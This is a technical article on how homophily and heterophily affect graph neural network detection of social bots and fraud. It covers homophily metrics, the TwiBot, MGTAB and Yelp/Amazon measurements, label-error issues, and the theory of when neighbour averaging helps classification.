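# Homophily and heterophily in graph neural networks, and the detection of camouflaged accounts

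## Graphs of accounts, and what homophily and heterophily mean

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that classifies members of a network using their own characteristics and those of the members around them. Researchers and companies use GNNs to find automated accounts (bots) on social media, and fraudulent users, reviews and payments on commercial platforms. GNNs work most simply when connections tend to join accounts of the same kind, which is called homophily. When connections tend to join accounts of different kinds, this is called heterophily. Operators of bots and fraudulent accounts can deliberately produce heterophily by connecting their accounts to ordinary users. Since about 2020, researchers have disputed how much heterophily harms GNNs.

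### From a platform to a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges. On a social platform, each account is usually a node and each follow an edge, so two accounts are neighbours if one follows the other. *TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) introduced what was then the largest dataset of this kind for Twitter. The collection started from the account of a machine-learning conference and moved outward along follows until it reached a million users. On a shop or review site, edges can instead connect nodes that share an attribute. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of two reviews by the same user, two payments from the same device and two users with the same IP address.

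Each node has features, a list of numbers that describes the account by itself. *BotRGCN* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021), which presents a Twitter bot detector of the same name, uses a language model to turn the profile description and the tweets into numbers. The detector adds six counts, including followers, likes and days of activity, and eleven profile settings, such as whether the account still has the default picture. Follower counts come from the graph, so even a model that ignores edges learns a little about an account's connections from features like these.

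Each node in the training data also has a label, "bot" or "human", and labels are harder to obtain than features. For TwiBot-22, five experts judged each of 1,000 accounts. The team trained seven classifiers on 800 of these, added eight hand-written rules, and combined the outputs to label all one million accounts, giving 860,057 humans and 139,943 bots. The labels matched the experts' on 90.5% of the accounts held back for testing. An error rate near one in ten matters for the study of homophily, because one wrong label changes whether each of that account's edges appears to join accounts of the same class. Three of the seven classifiers were GNNs, which may have biased the labels towards agreement between neighbours.

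### One round of aggregation

Aggregation is the step in which a GNN combines the features of a node's neighbours. The standard simple version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. For node $i$, one round computes

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right)$$

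Here $h_j^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers that represents node $j$ after $l$ rounds, starting with the node's features. $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$, and $\tilde d_i$ is their number plus one, because the node counts as its own neighbour. The model adds up these lists with the weights shown, multiplies the sum by a learned matrix $W^{(l)}$, and applies a non-linear function $\sigma$. It updates every node at once, so a second round brings in information from neighbours of neighbours. A last step turns each node's final list into class probabilities.

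If every account has ten links, every weight is 1/11 and the sum is a plain average. Suppose one feature, the share of an account's posts that contain advertising, is 0.9 for every bot and 0.1 for every human. A bot with two bots and eight humans as neighbours gets (3 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1) / 11 = 0.32. A human with one bot and nine humans as neighbours gets (1 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 0.17. Aggregation has reduced the gap between them from 0.8 to 0.15. If the bot had eight bots and two humans as neighbours, it would get 0.75 and remain far from the human. In real data, where features are noisy, a smaller gap does not always make the classes harder to tell apart, because averaging also reduces random differences among accounts of the same class.

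Accounts rarely have such equal numbers of links in practice. In a GCN, a neighbour with 10,000 links enters the bot's sum with a weight of about 0.003, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary user with ten links. A link to a celebrity therefore dilutes the bot's features about one-thirtieth as much.

The natural comparison for a GCN is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only a node's own features. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (Luan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) points out that removing the averaging from a GCN leaves exactly an MLP, so comparing the two isolates what the edges contribute. Kipf and Welling compared them in 2016 on citation networks, where papers mostly cite others in their own field. On Cora, a network of 2,708 documents in seven classes, the GCN's accuracy was 81.5% and the MLP's was 55.1%. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*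 (Zhu, Heimann and colleagues, 2020) reported that under strong heterophily an MLP can beat many GNNs. Later studies have found heterophilic graphs on which GNNs do well, and *What Is Missing In Homophily?* (Zheng, Luan and Chen, 2024) describes the influence of homophily on GNNs as still unclear and controversial.

### Homophily, heterophily and camouflage

The word homophily comes from sociology, where it means the tendency of similar people to form ties. In work on GNNs it usually refers to labels, so a graph is homophilic if its edges tend to join nodes of the same class and heterophilic if they tend to join nodes of different classes. Zheng and colleagues distinguish this from similarity of features. For example, if a bot copies a human's profile and follows that human, the edge between them is heterophilic in labels even though their features are alike.

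Whether fraudsters form homophilic or heterophilic graphs is an empirical question. Dou and colleagues start from the observation that fraudsters with the same goal tend to connect with each other. Zhu and colleagues cite online purchasing networks, where fraudsters connect more to accomplices than to other fraudsters. The pattern can differ between platforms, and on one platform it may depend on which type of edge one counts.

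Heterophily, which concerns the classes of connected nodes, is easy to confuse with heterogeneity. A graph is heterogeneous if it has more than one type of node or edge. *When Heterophily Meets Heterogeneity* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a financial network whose nodes are people and businesses and whose edges are wire transfers and cheques. If the fraudsters deal mostly with innocent customers, the network is heterophilic as well. Adding tweets, lists and hashtags as nodes to a graph of Twitter users makes it heterogeneous. TwiBot-22 does this, with four types of node and fourteen types of edge. BotRGCN has only users as nodes but treats "following" and "follower" as two types of edge, with separate learned weights for each. The choice of node and edge types does not determine how often an edge joins two bots.

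Relation camouflage means linking a bot or fraudulent account to many ordinary ones, such as those of reputable users, so that its neighbourhood looks ordinary. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls this interaction camouflage and counters it with two encoders, one that aggregates over neighbours and one that ignores them.

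Feature camouflage means making an account's own profile, text or behaviour resemble an ordinary account's, for instance by putting special characters into a fake review to get it past a text filter. *CSC* (2026) simulates it by replacing the text of selected bots with matched human text and leaving their links unchanged.

Only relation camouflage alters the graph's homophily. Feature camouflage leaves every edge and label unchanged, and does its damage by altering the features that the GNN averages.

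### Measuring homophily

Edge homophily is the share of all edges that join nodes of the same class:

$$h_{\text{edge}} = \frac{\text{number of edges that join nodes of the same class}}{\text{number of edges}}$$

Node homophily is the same share for the edges of one node, as *Adapting to Heterophilic Graph Data with Structure-Guided Neighbor Discovery* (2025) defines it:

$$h_{\text{node}}(i) = \frac{\text{number of neighbours of } i \text{ in the class of } i}{\text{number of neighbours of } i}$$

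Many papers follow *Geom-GCN* (2020) and report the average of this quantity over all nodes under the same name.

A hypothetical platform has 1,000 accounts, 100 of them bots. Every account has ten links, and 80% of the bots' links go to humans. Each link joins two accounts, so there are 5,000 links in total. The bots have 1,000 link ends, of which 800 connect to humans and the other 200 form 100 links between bots. The remaining 4,100 links are between humans. Edge homophily is therefore (100 + 4,100) / 5,000 = 0.84. Node homophily is 0.20 for the bots and averages 0.91 for the humans. Its average over all 1,000 accounts is also 0.84, so both overall measures are high despite the bots' low homophily.

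Whether 0.84 is high depends on what chance would give. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, answer this by imagining that every node keeps its number of links while all the link ends pair up at random. If the nodes of class $k$ hold $D_k$ link ends in total and the graph has $|E|$ edges, a random end belongs to class $k$ with probability $D_k/2|E|$, and both ends of an edge do so with the square of that. Adjusted homophily subtracts the sum of these squares from edge homophily and rescales the result so that a perfectly homophilic graph scores 1:

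$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h_{\text{edge}} - \sum_k \left(D_k/2|E|\right)^2}{1 - \sum_k \left(D_k/2|E|\right)^2}$$

On the example platform, the random share is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, so adjusted homophily is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

| Measure | Example platform | Random linking |
|---|---|---|
| Edge homophily | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Node homophily of the bots | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Node homophily of the humans | 0.91 | 0.90 |
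| Adjusted homophily | 0.11 | 0 |

With two classes, the adjusted figure equals the share of bots among the bots' neighbours minus the share of bots among the humans' neighbours, here 0.20 − 0.09. The formula measures class size by link ends, not accounts, which can make a large difference. If each of the 100 bots had 90 links, the bots would hold half of all link ends, and random linking would give a same-class share of 0.50 instead of 0.82.

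*Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows that the lowest value of adjusted homophily varies from graph to graph and that deleting a mixed edge can sometimes reduce the score. Neither problem arises with two classes, where the difference of shares is always −1 when every edge is mixed and otherwise always rises when a mixed edge is deleted. The survey *Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025) makes a third criticism, which does apply to bots, that unequal group sizes severely bias the measure. This seems to contradict Platonov and colleagues, who recommend the measure because class sizes do not bias it. But they guarantee only that random linking scores 0 whatever the class sizes, and other scores do depend on class sizes.

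Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose a replacement, unbiased homophily, which for bots and humans is

$$h_{\text{unb}} = \frac{\sqrt{c_{bb}\,c_{hh}} - c_{bh}}{\sqrt{c_{bb}\,c_{hh}} + c_{bh}}$$

where $c_{bb}$ and $c_{hh}$ are the shares of edges between two bots and between two humans, and $c_{bh}$ is half the share of mixed edges. The example platform has shares of 0.02, 0.82 and 0.08 and scores 0.23. A platform with equal numbers of bots and humans, equal numbers of links and the same unbiased score would have an adjusted homophily of 0.23 too. So the same preference for one's own kind gives an adjusted figure of 0.11 when bots are a tenth of the accounts and 0.23 when they are half.

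All of these calculations treat a link as mutual, but follows have a direction. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that no homophily measure for directed graphs can have all the properties they consider desirable. Direction matters for camouflage because an operator chooses whom a bot follows but has much less control over who follows it back.

### What the example platform implies

The example platform has an edge homophily of 0.84, which would ordinarily mark a graph as homophilic, but each bot there has four human neighbours for every bot neighbour. Humans supply 4,100 of the 4,200 same-class links, so the measure mostly reflects how humans connect. The effect is stronger when the minority is rarer. Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that a graph with classes in the ratio 98 to 2 and purely random edges has an expected edge homophily of 0.96. For two classes with the same number of links per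 node, the edge homophily expected from random linking is $f^2 + (1-f)^2$, where $f$ is the minority's share of the nodes. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) subtracts this baseline from edge homophily to correct for the effect. With the class sizes of TwiBot-22, the baseline is 0.76, so an edge homophily of 0.76 on that dataset would not be evidence that bots and humans link within their own class more than chance would predict.

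A fraud graph can look strongly homophilic simply because fraud is rare. Lin and colleagues examined a graph of card payments with about twelve legitimate payments for each fraudulent one. Payments connected through intermediate nodes had different labels in only 13.5% of cases, but random linking at those class sizes would give about 14%. Their index, which corrects for class sizes, came to 0.98. They interpret values near 1 as heterophily, but random linking gives 1 on a corrected scale, so it is sounder to conclude that these connections had almost no relation to fraud.

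*Mitigating Homophily Disparity in Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that in its benchmark graphs abnormal nodes have much lower average homophily than normal ones. Some of that gap arises simply because abnormal nodes are rare. On the example platform, random linking would give bots a node homophily of 0.10 and humans 0.90, even with no camouflage. Low homophily among bots is therefore evidence of camouflage only if it is lower than their share of the links would produce, or lower than it was for the same bots before they began to hide.

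By that standard the bots in the example are clustered, although 80% of their links go to humans. Bots make up 20% of a bot's neighbours, twice the 10% expected by chance, but only 9% of a human's neighbours. The neighbourhood pattern, meaning the mix of classes around the nodes of a given class, therefore still differs between the two groups, and a model that learned both patterns could use the difference. To erase it, the bots would have to send 90% of their links to humans, the share that random linking would produce. Above 90%, the patterns would differ again. If all the bots' links went to humans, bots would have no bot neighbours, while 11% of humans' neighbours would be bots.

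## What measurements of real bots and fraudsters show about their connections

Researchers who count the connections of known bots and fraudsters usually find that they lead to ordinary users, and several take this as evidence of camouflage. But because bots and fraudsters are usually a minority, random connections would also lead mostly to ordinary users. Each count therefore needs a comparison with chance, which papers on detection often omit.

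### Fraudulent reviews on Yelp and Amazon

Dou and colleagues, who distinguished feature camouflage from relation camouflage in 2020, also looked for both in review data. They reported the measurements alongside CARE-GNN, a detector that drops dissimilar neighbours before aggregating the rest. The nodes in their Yelp graph are 45,954 reviews of hotels and restaurants, of which 14.5% count as fraudulent because Yelp's own filter removed them. The nodes in their Amazon graph are 11,944 people who reviewed musical instruments, and 9.5% of them count as fraudulent because fewer than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful". An unhelpful reviewer is not necessarily a fraudster, so the Amazon figures describe fraud only loosely.

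Dou and colleagues report the average feature similarity and average label similarity for each of the three types of edge in each graph. Feature similarity is a score between 0 and 1 based on the distance between the features of two connected nodes. Label similarity depends on whether the two nodes have the same label.

| Graph | What the edge joins | Edges | Feature similarity | Label similarity |
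|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Reviews by the same user | 49,315 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Yelp | Reviews of the same product in the same month | 573,616 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Yelp | Reviews of the same product with the same star rating | 3,402,743 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Amazon | Users who reviewed a product in common | 175,608 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Amazon | Users who gave the same star rating within one week | 3,566,479 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
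| Amazon | Users with the most similar review texts (top 5%) | 1,036,737 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

Dou and colleagues treat low label similarity as a sign of successful camouflage. On that view, Yelp fraudsters' camouflage fails only on edges between reviews by the same user, where the similarity is 0.90.

The low scores are hard to interpret because the paper defines label similarity in two ways. In one passage it is edge homophily, the share of all edges that join nodes with the same label. In another, the score of 0.05 for reviews with the same star rating means that 5% of the neighbours of fraudulent reviews are fraudulent. The 0.05 cannot be edge homophily. These edges join every pair of reviews that share a product and a star rating, and in a group of $n$ such reviews, at most $n/(2(n-1))$ of the pairs can have different labels. The average review has about 148 neighbours of this type, so the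 groups are large and edge homophily could not fall much below 0.5.

About one in twenty neighbours of a fraudulent review is also fraudulent, whereas random linking would give 14.5% if every review had the same number of links. The graph links each review to every other review in its group, so a fake review cannot avoid the other fakes there. With groups this large, a share of 5% is possible only if fraudulent reviews hold at most about 7% of the link ends. The most likely reason is that fakes concentrate on products with fewer reviews, while popular products, which supply most of the links, attract mostly genuine reviews. Fraudsters do choose which products to review, so the low share is not entirely accidental, but it is weak evidence that they were trying to hide.

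Dou and colleagues attribute the 5% to class imbalance as well as camouflage. On Amazon, by contrast, edges between users who reviewed a product in common score 0.19. This is twice the fraudulent users' share of accounts, which suggests that fraudulent users tend to review the same products.

The evidence for feature camouflage is even weaker. On Yelp, feature similarity is high for every type of edge, and two types whose label similarity differs by 0.85 have nearly the same feature similarity (0.83 and 0.79). Dou and colleagues conclude that fraudsters make their features resemble those of ordinary users. But these averages include the many edges between two legitimate reviews, so they don't measure how closely fake reviews resemble genuine ones. On Amazon, the part of CARE-GNN that classifies users from their own features did about as well as the full network. Dou and colleagues attribute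 this to the features being informative enough to identify the fraudsters, which would hardly be true if the fraudsters had disguised them well.

### Three Twitter datasets

Research on bots relies heavily on three Twitter datasets, TwiBot-20, TwiBot-22 and MGTAB, and their construction affects any measurement of homophily.

*TwiBot-20* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) contains 229,573 accounts collected between July and September 2020. The team started from 40 accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, including those of Nancy Pelosi and Amazon, and traced follows outward for up to three steps. Only 11,826 accounts have labels, and 6,589 of these (56%) are bots. Five paid annotators judged each account by signs such as repeated tweets, irrelevant links and highly automated activity, and an account was labelled when four of the five agreed. The team resolved other cases by sending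 the account questions by direct message or examining it by hand, and discarded those still in dispute. Verified accounts automatically counted as human. None of these criteria involves whom an account follows, which is an advantage over TwiBot-22, whose labels came partly from GNNs.

TwiBot-22 is much larger and has a more realistic class balance, with 14% bots. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) cites estimates that 9–15% of Twitter users are bots. But to make the collection diverse, Feng and colleagues sometimes favoured neighbours whose profile data differed most from those of the account they were expanding, such as unverified neighbours of a verified account. If such profile data differ between bots and humans, this method selects edges between bots and humans more often than random sampling would, and the dataset will look more heterophilic than Twitter was.

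The MGTAB dataset has human-made labels for both bots and political stance, and several types of edge. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DualDet*, note that its publishers released processed features without the original text, which limits what others can check. Ran, Xiao and Xu (2025), in *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model*, kept only MGTAB's follow relationships, which gave them 9,443 accounts and 425,863 links. Of those accounts, 2,475 (26%) were bots.

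Edge homophily is 0.53 in TwiBot-20 and 0.92 in MGTAB. Given the class shares, random linking would give about 0.51 and 0.61, respectively. Adjusted homophily, which corrects for this baseline, is about 0.05 in TwiBot-20 and 0.79 in MGTAB, so links are almost unrelated to class in TwiBot-20 but strongly homophilic in MGTAB.

The result for MGTAB is less secure than it looks, because the baseline should use shares of link ends, not shares of accounts. If bots held only 4% of the link ends, random linking would also give 0.92. The average bot would then have about one-eighth as many links as the average human, which is a large gap but not an absurd one. Ran and colleagues found some reason for doubt when they tested SybilSCAR, an older method that spreads suspicion along links, on several datasets. It classified 90% of accounts correctly on Cresci-15, a dataset of fake followers, but only 49%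 on MGTAB, where it found almost none of the bots. The test sets were balanced, so 49% is no better than chance. Such a method should do well where bots link mainly to bots. Its failure may come from its settings, but it is also what one would expect if the 0.92 mostly reflected links between humans.

### Whom bots link to in TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22

A single homophily figure for a whole graph hides differences between classes and between edge directions. *BotSCL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a detector that learns similar representations for accounts of the same class, calculates homophily separately for each class and for the "follower" and "following" relations. Each figure is the share of edges starting at accounts of one class that end at accounts of the same class. The calculation uses only edges with labels at both ends, which in TwiBot-20 excludes every link to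 the 95% of accounts that have no label.

The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The other two follow by subtraction.

| Dataset and relation | Bots' edges that end at bots | Humans' edges that end at humans | Humans' edges that end at bots | Bots minus humans (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20, follower | 28.99% | 81.44% | 18.56% | +10.43 |
| TwiBot-20, following | 75.27% | 33.56% | 66.44% | +8.83 |
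| TwiBot-22, follower | 16.55% | 88.05% | 11.95% | +4.60 |
| TwiBot-22, following | 6.25% | 96.20% | 3.80% | +2.45 |

Wu and colleagues describe the bots in TwiBot-20 as heterophilic in the follower relation and more homophilic in the following relation, and those in TwiBot-22 as heterophilic in both. They suggest that the bots in TwiBot-22 are heterophilic because humans far outnumber them and often surround them. They still conclude that bots have "an active tendency" to interact more with humans.

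Their own figures do not support this conclusion. If bots sought out humans, a larger share of their edges than of humans' edges would end at humans. In all four rows, that share is instead 2 to 10 percentage points lower for bots. In TwiBot-22's following relation, for instance, 94% of bots' edges end at humans, compared with 96% of humans' edges.

The same comparison explains the contrast between relations in TwiBot-20. From the follower relation to the following relation, homophily rises from 29% to 75% for bots and falls from 81% to 34% for humans. Both changes occur because bots are common at the far end of "following" edges and uncommon at the far end of "follower" edges. The difference between bots and humans in their share of bot neighbors hardly changes.

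Edge direction also matters for interpreting the TwiBot-20 figures, since operators mainly control whom their bots follow. If a node's "following" edges lead to the accounts it follows, as the name suggests, the bots in TwiBot-20 mostly follow other bots, which is the opposite of relation camouflage. But humans would then also follow bots two-thirds of the time, which is surprising in a graph that grew outward from celebrities and politicians. The names of the two edge types may be swapped in this dataset. In that case, 71% of the accounts that bots follow are human, still less than the 81% for accounts that humans follow.

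Interaction data give a similar result. *A new sociology of humans and machines* reports that 76% of Twitter interactions were between humans, 19% went from bots to humans, 3% from humans to bots and 2% were between bots. Bots therefore directed about one in ten of the interactions they started at other bots, while humans directed about one in 26 of theirs at bots. The 2% share between bots is about twice what random pairing would produce.

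### Rarity, hiding and other reasons for linking to humans

The newest of these measurements comes from Niu and colleagues, who built DualDet from TwiBot-22 accounts that discussed Joe Biden, Donald Trump or vaccines. They count 17,816 follow links between bots and humans, and report that links between two bots are comparatively rare. They reasonably see this as a sign that bots and humans share the same social space. It doesn't show that the bots were hiding, because only 10,865 of the 124,802 users (8.7%) are bots, so a bot that picked accounts at random would pick a human 91% of the time.

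Two studies of retweets provide better evidence that the rarity of bots does not fully explain whom they connect to. *Detecting Influence Campaigns in Social Networks Using the Ising Model* (2018) examines accounts that discussed the Pizzagate conspiracy theory, among other datasets. For each account, it divides the number of retweets of humans by the number of different humans retweeted, then does the same for retweets of bots. This rate per target does not automatically rise when more humans are available. Bots retweeted each human target much more often than each bot target. *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018) finds the same pattern across several datasets and describes it as heterophily among bots and homophily among humans.

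These results make it unlikely that rarity alone explains the retweets. They do not establish that the bots were hiding, because a bot that amplifies a politician or a rumour will repeatedly retweet that politician or the human who started the rumour. The rate also measures how intensively a bot uses its existing connections, not how it chooses them. When a GNN works on a follow graph, its input records only whether a link exists.

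Other studies find bots that cluster. *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events* (2018) found that bots interacted with other bots around a vote more than chance would predict. About 46% of all interactions went from humans to bots, and only about 4% went from bots to humans. A graph of these interactions would therefore contain many heterophilic edges, nearly all of them started by humans.

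Rossetti and Zaman (2022), in *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump*, found a related structure among supporters of the QAnon conspiracy theory, about 10% of whom were bots. In the follower network, bots were hubs surrounded by otherwise isolated humans. They also call this network homophilic, but they seem to mean that believers follow believers, since they speak of echo chambers. Measured by account type, a bot whose popularity brings it only human followers has a node homophily of zero.

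Some operators deliberately build clusters of bots. Route Fifty's *Anatomy of a bot campaign* (2018) describes networks of political bots designed to follow and retweet one another, so that a message seems to come from many Americans at once. These links give the bots their reach but also make them easier to find through the graph. To hide them, an operator would have to give up some of that reach or add enough links to humans to mask the cluster.

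The evidence so far suggests that a bot's purpose strongly influences which accounts it links to. Fake followers, amplifiers and hubs will have different neighbourhoods even if their operators have never thought about GNNs. Camouflage is also difficult to recognise in data from a single point in time, because a well-camouflaged bot would have the same share of human neighbours as a human. The gaps of 2 to 5 points in TwiBot-22 could come from bots that deliberately copy ordinary behaviour, or from bots that follow popular accounts as everyone else does. Telling these apart would require tracking the same accounts over time to see whether their links changed after the platform began to remove bots.

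Recent publications have not yet changed this picture, because they largely reuse data on older accounts. DualDet (2026) takes its accounts and bot labels from TwiBot-22, and Ran and colleagues (2025) used both TwiBot datasets. The figures therefore describe bots from before chatbots based on large language models became widespread. Ran and colleagues expect such models to let bots produce convincing profiles and text, which would make detection from features harder. This prediction about feature camouflage does not cover whom such accounts would follow.

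### How label errors affect the measurements

All of these figures depend on knowing which accounts are bots. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, tested how much can be learned about bots in general from the labels in eleven datasets. They trained decision trees that classify an account using at most four yes-or-no questions. On TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best published detector. They then trained larger models on nine of ten datasets at a time and tested them on the tenth. Accuracy was 52% when TwiBot-20 was the test set.

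They attribute the success of the single question to how the dataset was collected. Collection began with well-known accounts, many of them verified, and followed their links to other accounts. Verified accounts tend to follow one another. Disagreement among annotators could remove an ordinary human account from the data, but never a verified one. The human class in TwiBot-20 therefore contains a core of prominent accounts that are linked for reasons unrelated to being human, and these links may account for some of the measured homophily of humans. TwiBot-22 partly shares the problem, since its hand-written labelling rules also use verified status.

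Hays and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more likely to suspect an account of being a bot if they disagree with its opinions. If users mainly follow people who share their politics, the accounts mistaken for bots in this way would be linked to each other, so the supposed bots would seem to cluster.

A harsher criticism concerns Botometer, a popular tool that scores how bot-like a Twitter account is. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) argues that studies which treat every account above some score as a bot have actually studied misclassified people, and it reports no credible example of a malicious social bot. The TwiBot labels do not rest on Botometer. This type of criticism applies more to the two retweet studies, because outside the hand-labelled Pizzagate accounts they used an algorithm's score with a cut-off of 0.5. If many of the accounts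 labelled as bots are really people, that would explain their human neighbours without rarity or camouflage.

In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023), Cresci, Yang and colleagues agree that bias, hyped results and misconceptions are widespread in the field, but reject the idea that this discredits it. They set out to refute fallacious arguments from both sceptics and enthusiasts. Cresci's group has supported the critics on one point. Hays and colleagues had found that checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" separated humans from bots with 98% accuracy in a widely used 2017 dataset. Cresci's group confirmed that the human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter.

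Labels also become outdated. *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* (2023) notes that bot scores fluctuated during a three-month study, and that Twitter's rules allowed researchers to share only account numbers and labels. Anyone who reused a dataset therefore had to download the accounts again, which combined old labels with new profiles and tweets.

Random labelling errors make the classes look more mixed than they are. The TwiBot-22 labels disagreed with the experts on 9.5% of test accounts. If that were the error rate for both bots and humans, and errors were unrelated to links, only about 36% of the accounts labelled as bots would really be bots, because humans far outnumber bots. The true gap between bots' and humans' shares of bot neighbours would then be about 3.5 times the measured one, or roughly 16 points instead of 4.6 in the follower relation. However, errors may well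 be less evenly spread, and those made by the GNNs that helped with the labelling are probably related to links, which would increase the measured gap.

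## What the mathematics says about averaging over dissimilar neighbours

Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021) open their argument in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* with a toy graph in which every link joins a blue node to an orange one. Each blue node has the feature value 0 and each orange node the value 1. If every node replaces its value with the average of its neighbours' values, all the blue nodes move to 1 and all the orange nodes to 0. A classifier trained on the new values still separates the classes perfectly. A second round of averaging swaps the values back. They argue that a GCN can do well on a heterophilic graph if nodes of the same class have similar neighbourhood patterns and nodes of different classes have different ones.

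Real nodes are noisier, so Ma and colleagues prove a more general theorem under four assumptions. A node's features come at random from a distribution that depends only on its class, and these features are bounded and independent of one another. Each neighbour's class is an independent random draw from a mix that depends only on the node's own class. After one round of averaging, without the non-linear step of a full GCN, all nodes of a class then have the same expected value, and nodes with more neighbours tend to land closer to it. For a single feature between −1 and 1, the chance of landing 0.5 or more from the expected value is at most 57% with 10 neighbours and 0.4% with 50. The classes remain distinguishable only if their expected values differ, which requires different neighbourhood patterns.

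### When averaging beats a node's own features

Ma and colleagues study when averaging improves on a node's own features, using a random graph with two classes of effectively equal size. Any two nodes have a link with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't. Each class's features scatter around a centre, with the same Gaussian noise for both classes. Most of the theory on heterophily relies on this model, called the contextual stochastic block model.

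Only the direction from one centre to the other matters for the derivation. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the centres in standard deviations of the noise, and put zero halfway between them. Bots then average $+\Delta/2$ and humans $-\Delta/2$. The best boundary is at zero, so each class's average is $\Delta/2$ standard deviations from it, and the error rate depends only on that distance.

Now replace each bot's value with the average over its $d$ neighbours. A share $p/(p+q)$ of them are bots and the rest are humans, so the new expected value is

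$$\frac{p}{p+q}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{2}-\frac{q}{p+q}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{2}=\frac{p-q}{p+q}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{2}$$

The bots have moved closer to the boundary. But averaging $d$ independent values also shrinks the noise, to $1/\sqrt{d}$ of what it was. Measured in the new, smaller standard deviations, the distance to the boundary is $\sqrt{d}\,\frac{|p-q|}{p+q}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{2}$. It exceeds the original $\Delta/2$ when

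$$d>\left(\frac{p+q}{p-q}\right)^2$$

This is the degree threshold of Ma and colleagues. The distance $\Delta$ has dropped out, so the threshold depends only on the links. It is also the same if $p$ and $q$ change places:

| Share of a node's links that stay within its class | Number of neighbours above which averaging helps |
|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | 1.56 |
| 80% or 20% | 2.8 |
| 70% or 30% | 6.25 |
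| 60% or 40% | 25 |
| 55% or 45% | 100 |
| 53% or 47% | 278 |
| 50% | no number is enough |

The top row is the case $p=9q$ or $q=9p$. Ma and colleagues give 1.23 for it, but their formula gives (10/8)², or about 1.56. With either figure, two neighbours are enough. The 53% row corresponds to the edge homophily of TwiBot-20, where a node would need about 278 neighbours before their average was more informative than its own features.

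Classification is therefore hardest when nodes of both classes have the same mix of neighbours. A graph in which 10% of links stay within a class is as easy as one in which 90% do, and much easier than one in which half do. Ma and colleagues call heterophily "good" when a node's neighbours reveal its class and "bad" when they don't, though "informative" and "uninformative" are more exact terms. When the researchers tested the idea by adding cross-class links to real graphs, a GCN's accuracy first fell and then recovered.

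The threshold is somewhat too low because its derivation counts the noise in the neighbours' features but ignores chance variation in how many neighbours come from each class. Including that variation multiplies the threshold by $1+\Delta^2pq/(p+q)^2$, so the better a node's own features are, the more neighbours it takes to improve on them. If the features alone classify 84% of nodes correctly ($\Delta=2$), the threshold rises from 278 neighbours to about 555.

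When $q$ is larger than $p$, the bots land on the human side of the boundary, as in the toy graph. A classifier trained on the averaged values learns to reverse the labels, but one trained earlier on links of a different kind cannot. *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?* (2025) analyses a classifier that stays fixed after training, and finds that a change in the homophily of the new graph can by itself lower the error rate. In bot detection, the concern is a change that raises it. An operator who changes a bot's links after the detector is trained may mislead the detector, even if the new pattern would be just as informative to a retrained one.

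The symmetry between homophily and heterophily extends beyond simple averaging. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2025) describes the links of the same kind of random graph with a number $\lambda$, which is positive under homophily and negative under heterophily. The information in the links is $\lambda^2$, so the sign does not matter. In a sparse graph, $\lambda^2$ is the average number of neighbours multiplied by $\left(\frac{p-q}{p+q}\right)^2$. For a node with an average number of neighbours, the condition of Ma and colleagues is therefore the same as $\lambda^2>1$. When $\lambda^2$ is below 1, no method can learn anything about the classes from the links alone, without features or labels. The degree threshold thus reflects a limit on what the links reveal as well as a weakness of GCNs.

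Duranthon and Zdeborová also calculate the effect of further rounds of averaging. One round falls well short of the best accuracy that any method could reach on such data. More rounds bring a model close to it, but only if each round adds back part of the node's previous representation, which is called a residual connection. Without it, repeated averaging can make all nodes' representations alike, a problem called oversmoothing.

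### Why the symmetry fails when bots are rare

The same derivation works for classes of different sizes. Let $a$ be the share of bots among a bot's neighbours and $b$ the share of bots among a human's neighbours. Averaging shrinks the distance between the two classes from $\Delta$ to $|a-b|\Delta$, so it helps when

$$d>\frac{1}{(a-b)^2}$$

With two classes, $a-b$ is the adjusted homophily of the graph, so the threshold is $1/(a-b)^2$. On the example platform with 1,000 accounts, $a$ is 0.20 and $b$ is 0.09, and the threshold is 81 neighbours. Accounts there have ten neighbours each, so a model given only the neighbours' average would find bots less accurately than one that ignored the graph.

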